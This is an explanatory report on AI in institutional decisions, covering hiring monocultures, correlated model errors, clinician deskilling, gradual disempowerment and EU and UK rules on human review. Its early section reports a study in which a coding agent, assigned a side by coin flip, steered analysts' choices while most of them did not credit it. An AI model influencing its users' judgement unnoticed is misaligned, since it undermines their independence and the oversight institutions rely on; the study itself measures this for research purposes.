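| Which farms to assess | All members, or only those enrolled in the programme | 81% |

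On average the analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. So they chose a given option about 86% of the time when the coin picked it and about 14% of the time when the coin picked the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. In the Utah bail trial, seeing a recommendation for release made judges about 8 percentage points more likely to release someone. The comparison gives only a rough idea of scale, because the judges had settled habits and didn't work alongside the tool for an hour.

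Timing seems to explain part of this. In 77% of the decisions, the agent argued for a position before the analyst had taken one, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency of the first number or proposal in a discussion to pull later ones towards it. Many of the analysts probably had no view yet for the agent to overcome.

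The agent could also change the minds of analysts who already had a view. They switched sides in 60% of cases when it disagreed with them, compared with only 6% when it agreed, so few of the switches after a disagreement would have happened anyway.

Analysts usually accepted the option the agent argued for, although a coin flip had decided which one that was and the agent made an equally respectable case for the other option to analysts with the same data. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that every option was defensible and that people can accept a sound argument without giving up their independence. Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument isn't a fault, and nobody here was following a wrong answer, unlike the people whom Shaw and Nave's chatbot misled. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. But the agent rarely explained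 why a competent analyst might disagree with it, so even analysts who were persuaded had not necessarily compared the two cases.

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. When they had to justify them, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. In the final survey, 52% of respondents considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's, although the agent had influenced them about as much as the others. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that six participants guessed the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but none suspected a coin flip. A government department that asks its analysts whether AI affected their conclusions may therefore get sincere but wrong answers.

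### From method to recommendation

The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured closure. The main statistical model, which adjusts for differences between participants, estimates the effect at 17 percentage points (*p* = 0.069). If the agent's final preference made no difference, an effect at least this large in that direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. TecnoAndroid reports a lower *p*-value, 0.037, without the adjustments. With 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect or exaggerated a small one.

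By that stage the analysts had a numerical result and a standard to judge it by, a productivity gain of 3 to 4%, which left less room for advice. But the result depended on the earlier choices. Suppose the programme led farms to buy more fertiliser, so that their crops grew by 10% and their costs by 12%. Yield per hectare would rise 10%, well above the standard, but yield per dollar of cost would fall almost 2%. An analyst could then apply the standard correctly and recommend either expansion or closure, depending on an arbitrary choice of what to measure.

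Herdağdelen and colleagues found signs of this in their data. Among analysts who recommended either expansion or closure, the sides the coin had assigned on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs repeating with new participants. Still, it suggests that an institution could reserve the final decision for a human and lose most of what it hoped to protect. Turner similarly worries that an analysis can have correct code and sums and still depend on choices its author barely considered.

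The 86% probably overstates what happens in ordinary work. The researchers told the agent to advocate so that they could measure the effect. An ordinary user can get more balanced advice by asking for both sides. The trial used one task with artificial data and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The analysts knew the statistics but not farming, and someone who had run a cooperative might have had firmer views about what to measure. Nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. The researchers also publicly registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

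However, an ordinary agent isn't neutral either. One with no assigned side made the same five choices in 91% of its test runs. This kind of work is already common in research that informs policy. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026. Of those surveyed, 20% regularly used coding agents, and the rate among economists was 39%. The respondents had volunteered for a study that offered free access to Claude, so the figures may be somewhat high for that date.

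### What the analysts gained

The same trial suggests that agents can improve the work. Analysts who used one took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for those who worked alone. Three of the 50 agent users made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who worked alone. The groups aren't comparable, because the people who chose to work alone had less experience on average, so it's unclear how much of the difference was due to the agent. But a manager who banned agents to protect independent judgement might get reports that are more independent but contain more mistakes.

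A randomised trial at Microsoft gives stronger evidence of a benefit. Security analysts sort through many emails that employees report as phishing, or attempts to trick them into giving away passwords or money. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) compared analysts who had help from Microsoft's own AI agent with analysts who did not. Those with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real phishing emails per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate.

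The agent helped by reordering the queue and explaining its verdicts. Elsewhere, the same features can steer people without their noticing. They probably worked well here because a reported email either is phishing or isn't, and an analyst can often tell by looking at it. Microsoft was testing a product it sells, so an independent repeat would be useful. Its result is still compatible with Anthropic's, because Microsoft's trial measured whether people got right answers, while Anthropic's used questions that had no single right answer.

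### When models guess

The West Ham match was a guess that looked like a fact. According to The Blaze, OpenAI acknowledges that its research tool can also invent facts and has trouble telling authoritative information from rumours. A model with more knowledge guesses less often, which makes it more useful overall, but its remaining mistakes are harder to catch.

In an invented example, two models each get 100 questions. The weaker model answers 60 correctly and the stronger one 90. Each guesses on 60% of the questions it can't answer correctly and declines to answer the rest.

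| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 24 | 6 |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 29% | 6% |
| Chance that ten random checks find no error | 3% | 52% |

The stronger model makes 18 fewer mistakes, a large improvement. But an official who checks ten of its answers is more likely than not to find no errors, whereas an official who checks ten of the weaker model's answers would almost certainly find at least one. The stronger model's remaining mistakes are also likely to concern obscure matters, where the official can't recognize a false answer from memory. For example, a false claim about a match between two real clubs is easy to believe unless the reader follows one of them.

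An agency might therefore prefer a model that gets slightly fewer questions right but more often declines to answer instead of guessing, especially if a wrong answer could cost someone a payment. To choose, the agency would need to know how many questions each model gets right and how often each one guesses. Even a model that rarely invents facts may misread a contract or leave a letter out of a summary. Counting wrong answers also could not have revealed the agent's influence on the analysts' choices of method, because neither option was wrong.

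## What happens when many institutions rely on the same systems for years?

Someone wrongly rejected by one employer can apply to another, and a patient can ask a second doctor. These second chances help much less if both employers or both doctors use the same software. Over several years, institutions may also lose the staff who could tell that the software was wrong. Some writers also expect people to lose much of their influence over institutions.

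### One mistake at ten employers

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use one model that always gives the same applicant the same answer, the chance is 20%. If five use one model and five use another, and the two models' mistakes are independent, the chance is 4%.

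Each employer makes the same number of mistakes in all three cases, so none would notice a difference by checking its own error rate. The cases differ in how those mistakes are spread across applicants. When employers decide independently, almost every good applicant gets through somewhere, but when they all use a single model, one in five is rejected by all of them.

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), explain why it matters morally when many institutions rely on the same system. An employer that rejects someone for an arbitrary reason, such as a quirk in the data its hiring software was trained on, usually does that person no serious wrong, because nobody has a right to one particular job. But if the same quirk excludes the person from a large part of the labour market, they lose opportunities that everyone needs, for no good reason. The argument applies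 only when the reason is a bad one, so surgeons without a licence have no complaint even though every hospital turns them away.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All of these employers used pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on how they played online games. It trained a model for each client to pick out people who played like the client's current staff, though 42 of the models served more than one company. Twelve of the games were the same for every job, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone for that long.

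Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, reports that 10% of people who applied for four positions got no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. The software turned down about 42% of all applications. If its decisions had been independent at that rate, about 3% and 0.02% of these applicants, respectively, would have got no recommendations. This comparison is rough because people who apply many times may choose harder jobs, but Bommasani and colleagues also found that more people were rejected everywhere they applied than chance would explain.

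They contrast this with an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms, where applicants were rejected by every firm they applied to about as often as independent decisions would predict. But that study used fictitious applicants, whom researchers design to be similarly qualified. Real applicants differ more, so some will be rejected everywhere even if each employer judges them separately. The contrast therefore probably makes the software look somewhat worse than it was.

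A simulation gives better evidence that these people were not unemployable. If everyone had applied for all 1,746 positions, at least one model would have recommended each applicant. Nobody can apply for that many jobs. Applicants would need to send 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The study did not test whether the games predict good work, so it can't show how many of the rejections were mistakes.

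The same groups can also lose out repeatedly. US guidelines treat a hiring process as suspect if it selects one group less than four-fifths as often as the group it selects most often. Pymetrics passed this test when the researchers pooled all its recommendations. When they examined each position separately, about 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications.

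### When a more accurate model makes hiring worse

Besides leading employers to make the same mistakes, a common model can make hiring worse overall, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the two firms' staff make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

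The proof needs two conditions:

- If two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking is still better, on average, than the second choice in the same ranking.
- The firm that hires second gets a better person, on average, if the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking.

Under these conditions, no matter how good the staff are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would do better to use, whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would hire better people if both relied on their staff. The firm that hires second loses out when both use the algorithm, because it gets the algorithm's second choice. A fresh ranking might have put first a strong candidate the other firm had overlooked.

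For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each pair that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies that ranking's likelihood by 0.5 for staff and by 0.46 for the algorithm. This is the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss. Staff then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

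| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Switching to the algorithm pays in both columns, so both firms switch, and each ends up with 6.18 instead of 6.21.

The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears if the algorithm puts the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time. The theorem shows that greater accuracy for each firm doesn't guarantee better hiring overall, but not that sharing a model usually does harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can get in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. This is somewhat reassuring about overall welfare, but it doesn't help the people whom every firm turns down.

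### How often language models make the same mistakes

Institutions could try to avoid shared mistakes by buying from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach by comparing 71 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models tested on a second set of questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

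Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Buying the best model from each of several companies may therefore add less variety than a buyer expects. Newer models show signs of the same problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and one of Anthropic's Claude models chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions that both got wrong, about twice the rate expected by chance. Fifteen questions is a very small sample, though both models also tended to be confident in their shared errors.

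Shared errors greatly reduce the value of asking several models. If the errors of *N* models all have correlation ρ with one another, averaging their answers is worth as much as averaging *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different small models making rough numerical estimates. At that level, 30 models are worth about 1.65 independent ones, so an official who consulted all 30 would learn less than from two independent models.

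Researchers dispute what such figures measure. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out that models may fail together because a question is hard, as students do in an exam. When they accounted for each question's difficulty, the excess agreement between models shrank a great deal and in some cases became slightly negative. Two of the three had worked on the earlier papers, one with Kleinberg and the other with Kim.

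However, the researchers had to estimate each question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions that expose it will look hard, and the blind spot will disappear from the results. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models hardly seemed related. The similarity emerged only after they added other companies' models for comparison. They conclude that nobody can yet tell which explanation is right for the 72 commercial and open models they studied.

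When three models wrongly refuse the same claimant, the harm to the claimant is the same whether the models share a flaw or the case was just hard to judge. But the agency needs to know the reason to choose a remedy. A caseworker may catch the error if it comes from a shared flaw. If the case is hard for everyone, the caseworker may get it wrong too, and the agency would do better to ask for another document.

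Kim and colleagues also simulated the effects on hiring, using real CVs and job descriptions. Twenty firms hiring for the same job each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. That share would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if each firm's decisions about applicants had been independent of the others', and 75% if all the firms had used the same model.

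Sharing a model also had advantages in the simulation. When each firm could hire only one person, the applicants the shared model favoured got several offers and could choose the job they liked best. Sharing also helped people who had no time to apply widely. When firms chose at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used one model. Firms did best when each used the latest model from a different company, even though those models were more alike than randomly selected models, so accuracy mattered more than variety.

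These advantages partly depend on jobs being scarce. The number of people hired stays about the same, so when every firm overlooks one person, someone else gets the job. Many public benefits don't work like that. If the software in every office wrongly refuses the same disabled claimant, nobody else receives the money.

### Losing the people who could check

Using a system for years can also make people worse at their jobs. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that carry out colonoscopies, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but doctors still did many procedures without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared procedures from the three months before the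 change with those from the three months after.

| Procedures | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without using it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, using it | 734 | 25.3% |

In procedures without AI, detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

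It's less certain that AI caused the fall. The study was observational and didn't randomly assign patients to AI, so the patients before and after may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something, which would be easier to reverse. A trial could separate these explanations by giving AI to randomly chosen doctors for some months and then testing everyone without it.

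The table also shows how a loss of skill can make a system look better than it is. A hospital that compared procedures with and without AI after the change would find that AI raised detection by about 3 points. But detection with AI was still about 3 points lower than unaided detection had been before. If the doctors did get worse, the hospital would be crediting the AI with making up part of a loss that the AI had helped to cause. The hospital could discover this only from records made before the change, and an agency that has used software for a decade may have none that are still relevant.

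An institution that no longer has people who can do the task will also find it hard to stop using the system. Suppose 200 caseworkers assess 100,000 claims a year. The agency then adopts software and stops training new caseworkers, and a tenth of those remaining leave each year. After ten years about 70 are left, enough to assess 35,000 claims a year. If a court banned the software, nearly two-thirds of claimants would have to wait. The agency would therefore have a strong reason to defend the software in court, and a vendor could charge much more at the next renewal.

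Keeping the ability to check the software costs much less. Four caseworkers could assess a random sample of 2,000 claims a year without seeing the software's answers, which would give the agency a fair estimate of how often the software is wrong. But they would need to keep handling whole cases to stay in practice, and someone would eventually have to train their replacements. The checks are easy to cut from a budget because they appear to achieve nothing as long as the software works.

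Some skills can be lost without harm. Few accountants can still add long columns of figures quickly in their heads, but calculators are reliable enough that nobody needs them to. Losing a skill is more dangerous if the system that replaced it makes mistakes that only a skilled person would recognise, or if it fails in many places at once. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, warn that if AI came to run large parts of society, several critical systems could malfunction together. Every affected institution would then need its former staff back at the same time.

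### Optimising what can be measured

In a 2019 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how society could go wrong through many systems that each do what people ask. Machine learning is good at improving a number, but that can be easier than achieving the real goal. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to make people feel informed than to inform them. Christiano expects the systems to become much better at the measurable versions of such goals, while people's ability to pursue the real goals improves more slowly. He expects institutions to respond by adding better measures, but in time these will fail too. People will also find it harder to work out what went wrong, because optimisation will have shaped the reports they rely on.

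Christiano's argument depends on institutions continuing to steer by measures that no longer reflect their purposes. NaviHealth's targets for matching its forecasts are an example. The health-cost software is a weaker example, because the manufacturer helped researchers change the target after they showed that it disadvantaged Black patients. The argument would be weaker if institutions repeatedly made corrections like that before much harm was done. It would also be weaker if language models made hard-to-measure goals easier to pursue, for instance by judging whether a letter answers a claimant's question, though an institution would still need a way to tell whether such judgements were right.

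### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose most of their influence over society without any AI system trying to seize power. They would end up, in a phrase that Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, quote from the paper, "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". The argument has roughly four premises:

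- Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, customers and audiences.
- AI will be able to do more and more of this work at lower cost.
- Competition will push companies and states to use it, even if those in charge would prefer to keep people involved.
- Losses in one area will make losses in others harder to resist. People who earn less, for example, have less money to spend on political campaigns.

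This differs from Danaher's objection to opaque government because it could happen even if everyone understood every system. It also doesn't require an AI to gain the control that people lose. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. By that definition, a town whose offices can no longer correct their own software has lost some control, even though the software has no goals of its own. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) similarly treats the "systemic disempowerment" of humanity as a separate worry from takeover by AI. Bales assumes a world where many governments and companies still share power and no AI agent has insatiable goals, and argues only that catastrophe is still plausible enough there to deserve study.

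The first premise seems the most doubtful. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are very careful not to upset them, because they vote. The law can give people influence that doesn't depend on their usefulness. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work, and that a government that didn't need anyone's labour or taxes might eventually stop honouring such laws. Oil-rich states are a partial comparison. Many of them get their revenue without taxing citizens much and largely ignore what citizens want, but Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

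The argument would be weaker if governments that drew a growing share of their revenue from automated industries still lost elections, obeyed courts and spent money as voters wished. It would be stronger if people's wages, legal challenges and votes all came to matter less in the places that automated most. Nobody has yet observed the whole process. In the cases of false debts and wrongly stopped benefits, people struggled to influence institutions, but most of those institutions eventually had to answer to courts, journalists or parliaments.

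### Do AI systems destroy institutions?

The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, make a stronger claim about a shorter period. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", by which they mean things like the rule of law, universities and a free press. They argue that these work through people who pass on know-how, give reasons and sometimes refuse to go along, and that AI used exactly as its designers intended weakens all of this:

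- It erodes expertise. When one employee takes over from another, the newcomer learns the work and adapts it to new conditions. Software that replaces the first employee ends that exchange.
- It short-circuits decisions. Rules disappear into the software, so staff no longer consider whether a rule is fair or makes sense in a particular case. Nor does software risk its job to object. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and did not pass it on.
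- It isolates people. Someone who puts questions to a chatbot instead of a colleague gets less practice at handling disagreement, and colleagues have fewer occasions to build trust.

Hartzog and Silbey know of more hopeful proposals. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, for example, would let bureaucracies use AI if particular people stay accountable and staff can verify that it works. Hartzog and Silbey reply that institutions weaken such conditions when they are under pressure to save time or money. The aged-care tool that Australian assessors could not override supports their argument.

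Their conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. They cite early research on loss of skill, including a survey in which office workers reported putting less thought into tasks they did with AI, but offer no measurements of their own. They also argue that AI harms an institution when it is right, because staff lose skills, and when it is wrong, because someone has to repair the damage. Both can happen, but if accuracy and error both count as harm, the argument has to be tested some other way, such as by following institutions that have used AI for many years. If those institutions still trained newcomers, revised their rules after complaints and had staff who overruled the software, the claim that AI is fatal by design would be false. The child-protection workers in Pennsylvania noticed faulty scores, which is a small piece of evidence against that claim.

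Andrew Perlman, a law school dean, replied in January 2026 that Hartzog and Silbey describe institutions as they are supposed to work, and asked what AI-assisted institutions should be compared with. He argues that it makes little sense to compare flawed AI advice with a competent lawyer's when the person seeking it can't afford a lawyer and would often get no advice otherwise. In a Jotwell review of both papers, Paul Horwitz says this partly misses the point, because an institution is more than the services it delivers, but he adds that respect for roles and rules was declining before AI. If he is right, AI is speeding up a decline it didn't start, and removing the software would not restore the institution.

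In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already given reasons to expect a less dramatic outcome. They separate progress in AI methods from the adoption of AI, which depends on how fast people and organisations can change. Factories needed nearly 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and people to stay in control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They also expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

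Rapid adoption in high-stakes work without such controls would count against them. The Veterans Affairs contract tool seems to be one example. Hiring is a less clear example. Bommasani and colleagues report that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, but that figure includes fairly simple software, and the practice took many years to spread.

Slow adoption doesn't fully answer the other arguments either, because the process Kulveit and colleagues describe is gradual and skills can fade over a decade. A slower pace gives people more time to correct mistakes, but they have to find the mistakes first. Pymetrics had been selling its software for years before outside researchers, with access to its records, could count the applicants it rejected at every employer they applied to. No employer could have identified these applicants from its own files, which show only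 its own rejections.

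## Does a human reviewer prevent the harm?

Lawmakers who worry about automated decisions usually require a person to be involved. A reviewer prevents harm only by noticing that the software is wrong and changing the outcome. European law gives reviewers the power to change the outcome but sets no standard for how many mistakes they should catch.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows serious decisions about a person to be made solely by software only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly agreed. A company could try to avoid the rule by selling only a score and leaving the decision to its customers.

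In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that harder with *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after getting negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that lenders made the actual decisions.

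The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, a rejected applicant might not get a proper explanation, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain how it calculated the score, and the lender might have that duty but lack the information. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, and the Court left it to the German court to decide whether one did.

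It can be hard to establish whether a lender draws strongly on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's statement that banks refused almost every consumer whose score was too low. As with the university admissions scores, the high refusal rate alone doesn't prove that the scores caused the refusals, and few courts will have a randomised experiment to test whether they did.

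*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act deals more directly with the reviewer. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since flight crews trained about this bias still missed problems that the computer failed to report.

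Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, only 4% get past both when they judge independently, but 20% do when one simply trusts the other. However, the law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which can detain people, on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate.

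Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and an amending law followed in July 2026. According to the law's text on EUR-Lex, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) says organisations using high-risk systems will still have specific duties on staff competence and training.

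Systems already in use before the start date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A private employer that installs a hiring tool in November 2027 and doesn't change its design may therefore never have to comply. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The EU may also loosen Article 22 of the GDPR. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that the Commission's proposal would let a company justify automation merely by having designed its service to depend on it. Member states have agreed on their negotiating position for the wider package, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, but the European Parliament has not yet agreed on its own.

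The United Kingdom has loosened its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may let software make most significant decisions on its own, as long as they tell people and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The tighter restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature shouldn't count. But when software lawfully makes the decision, a person might look at the case only if somebody asks. Most people in Robodebt's pilots didn't respond to their letters, so a right that depends on asking would fail to protect many of the people it is meant for.

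### The case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some reserved the final say for an official, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of these policies depend on people being able to judge an algorithm's output, which experiments suggest people do badly.

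*Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024) reviews some of this evidence for France's data protection authority. In a laboratory study by Green and a colleague, people who predicted reoffending with an algorithm's help did worse than the algorithm alone. They also couldn't tell how well they or the algorithm had done. In a psychiatric study by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians chose treatments about equally well with and without a system's recommendations, but did worse with wrong recommendations than with none.

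Green also objects that oversight rules make flawed tools look legitimate. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who has the final say, without showing that the tool works or that the official can correct it. Medicare's contractors are paid to make refusals, and they could give a similar answer because a clinician must approve each one. Green would instead require agencies to produce evidence that a tool and its oversight work before they adopt the tool.

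*Putting a human in the loop* (2024), by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, supports both objections. They asked 292 people online to choose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. Participants chose the algorithm about two-thirds of the time, and 7 percentage points more often if they could monitor and adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, and letting them adjust the recommendations reduced overall accuracy.

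So the option to intervene made people more likely to use the algorithm but didn't improve the decisions. The increase in uptake was modest, though, and an online prediction task is very different from work in a benefits office, where a reviewer might have a file to read or a claimant to telephone. The study is good evidence that a right to override doesn't guarantee useful overrides, but it doesn't show that reviewers generally make things worse.

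### The reviewer who takes the blame

A reviewer who couldn't realistically have prevented an error may still be held responsible for it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, the nearest person takes the blame, which protects the technology and its owner instead. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes Elish's description of a person who "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails.

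The aftermath of a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 fits this description. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. Federal investigators found that the employee behind the wheel had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the employee, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

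The employee was partly to blame, but Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a car that usually needed no help, and people are bad at staying alert in such jobs. If only the reviewer is held responsible for a mistake, the organisation has less reason to redesign the work.

### When review works

Reviewers can catch errors when they have information that didn't come from the software, time to use it and authority to act on it. The child-protection workers in Pennsylvania who noticed faulty risk scores had all three, as did the Australian officers who checked income mismatches before Robodebt.

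Whether people form an opinion before they see the advice may also matter. Bad advice misled some doctors, whether they thought it came from a machine or a person, and Barot suggests that these doctors may not have formed a view before they saw it. Barot also cites research that found advice had less influence when it contradicted an opinion people already held.

An agency could therefore ask reviewers to write down their own decision first, then show them the software's output and have them reconsider any case where the two differ. This takes longer, and the software would save no work if reviewers handled every case this way. But the agency could reserve the procedure for cases where a mistake would be hard to undo.

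Reviewers also need practice. The Straits Times article reports that airlines teach pilots how automation can fail and encourage them to fly by hand from time to time. A caseworker who only approves software's decisions gets no similar practice in making them.

### Too many cases and too little time

Before the software makes its first decision, staffing can show whether human review is realistic. In the earlier fraud example, the software flagged 58,500 claimants. If a proper check takes half an hour, the agency needs 29,250 hours, or about 20 full-time reviewers working 1,500 hours a year. If it hires two, they have about three minutes per case. Even conscientious, well-trained reviewers can't read a file and telephone an employer in that time.

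Some reviewers spend very little time on each case. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had used software to help refuse more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can read a medical file that quickly. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the software sped up payment for routine tests and that the review didn't deny anyone care because it came after treatment. But a patient could still be left with the bill.

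Barot concludes that very short deadlines make people follow an algorithm more closely, although Shaw and Nave found no such effect in their chatbot experiments.

Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search bags. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. An accurate system still leaves fewer errors in total, but its reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

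### Facial recognition matches with warnings

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The state police had used facial recognition software to match a still from the shop's security video with his driving licence photo. Their report warned that the match was "an investigative lead only" and wasn't probable cause for an arrest. Before arresting him, Detroit police showed a set of photos to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video, and she picked Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody for a crime he hadn't committed.

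The photo line-up was a weaker check than it appeared, because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and a witness is quite likely to pick an innocent person who looks like the culprit. The table uses invented figures to show how much two kinds of further evidence should change a 30% chance that a match is right.

| Further evidence | Chance of finding it if the match is right | Chance of finding it if the match is wrong | Chance the match is right after finding it |
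|---|---|---|---|
| Witness picks the person from photos | 70% | 50% | 38% |
| Phone records place the person at the scene | 90% | 5% | 89% |

An officer who treats the witness's choice as independent confirmation will be far too confident. The phone records are much stronger evidence because they don't depend on what the person looks like.

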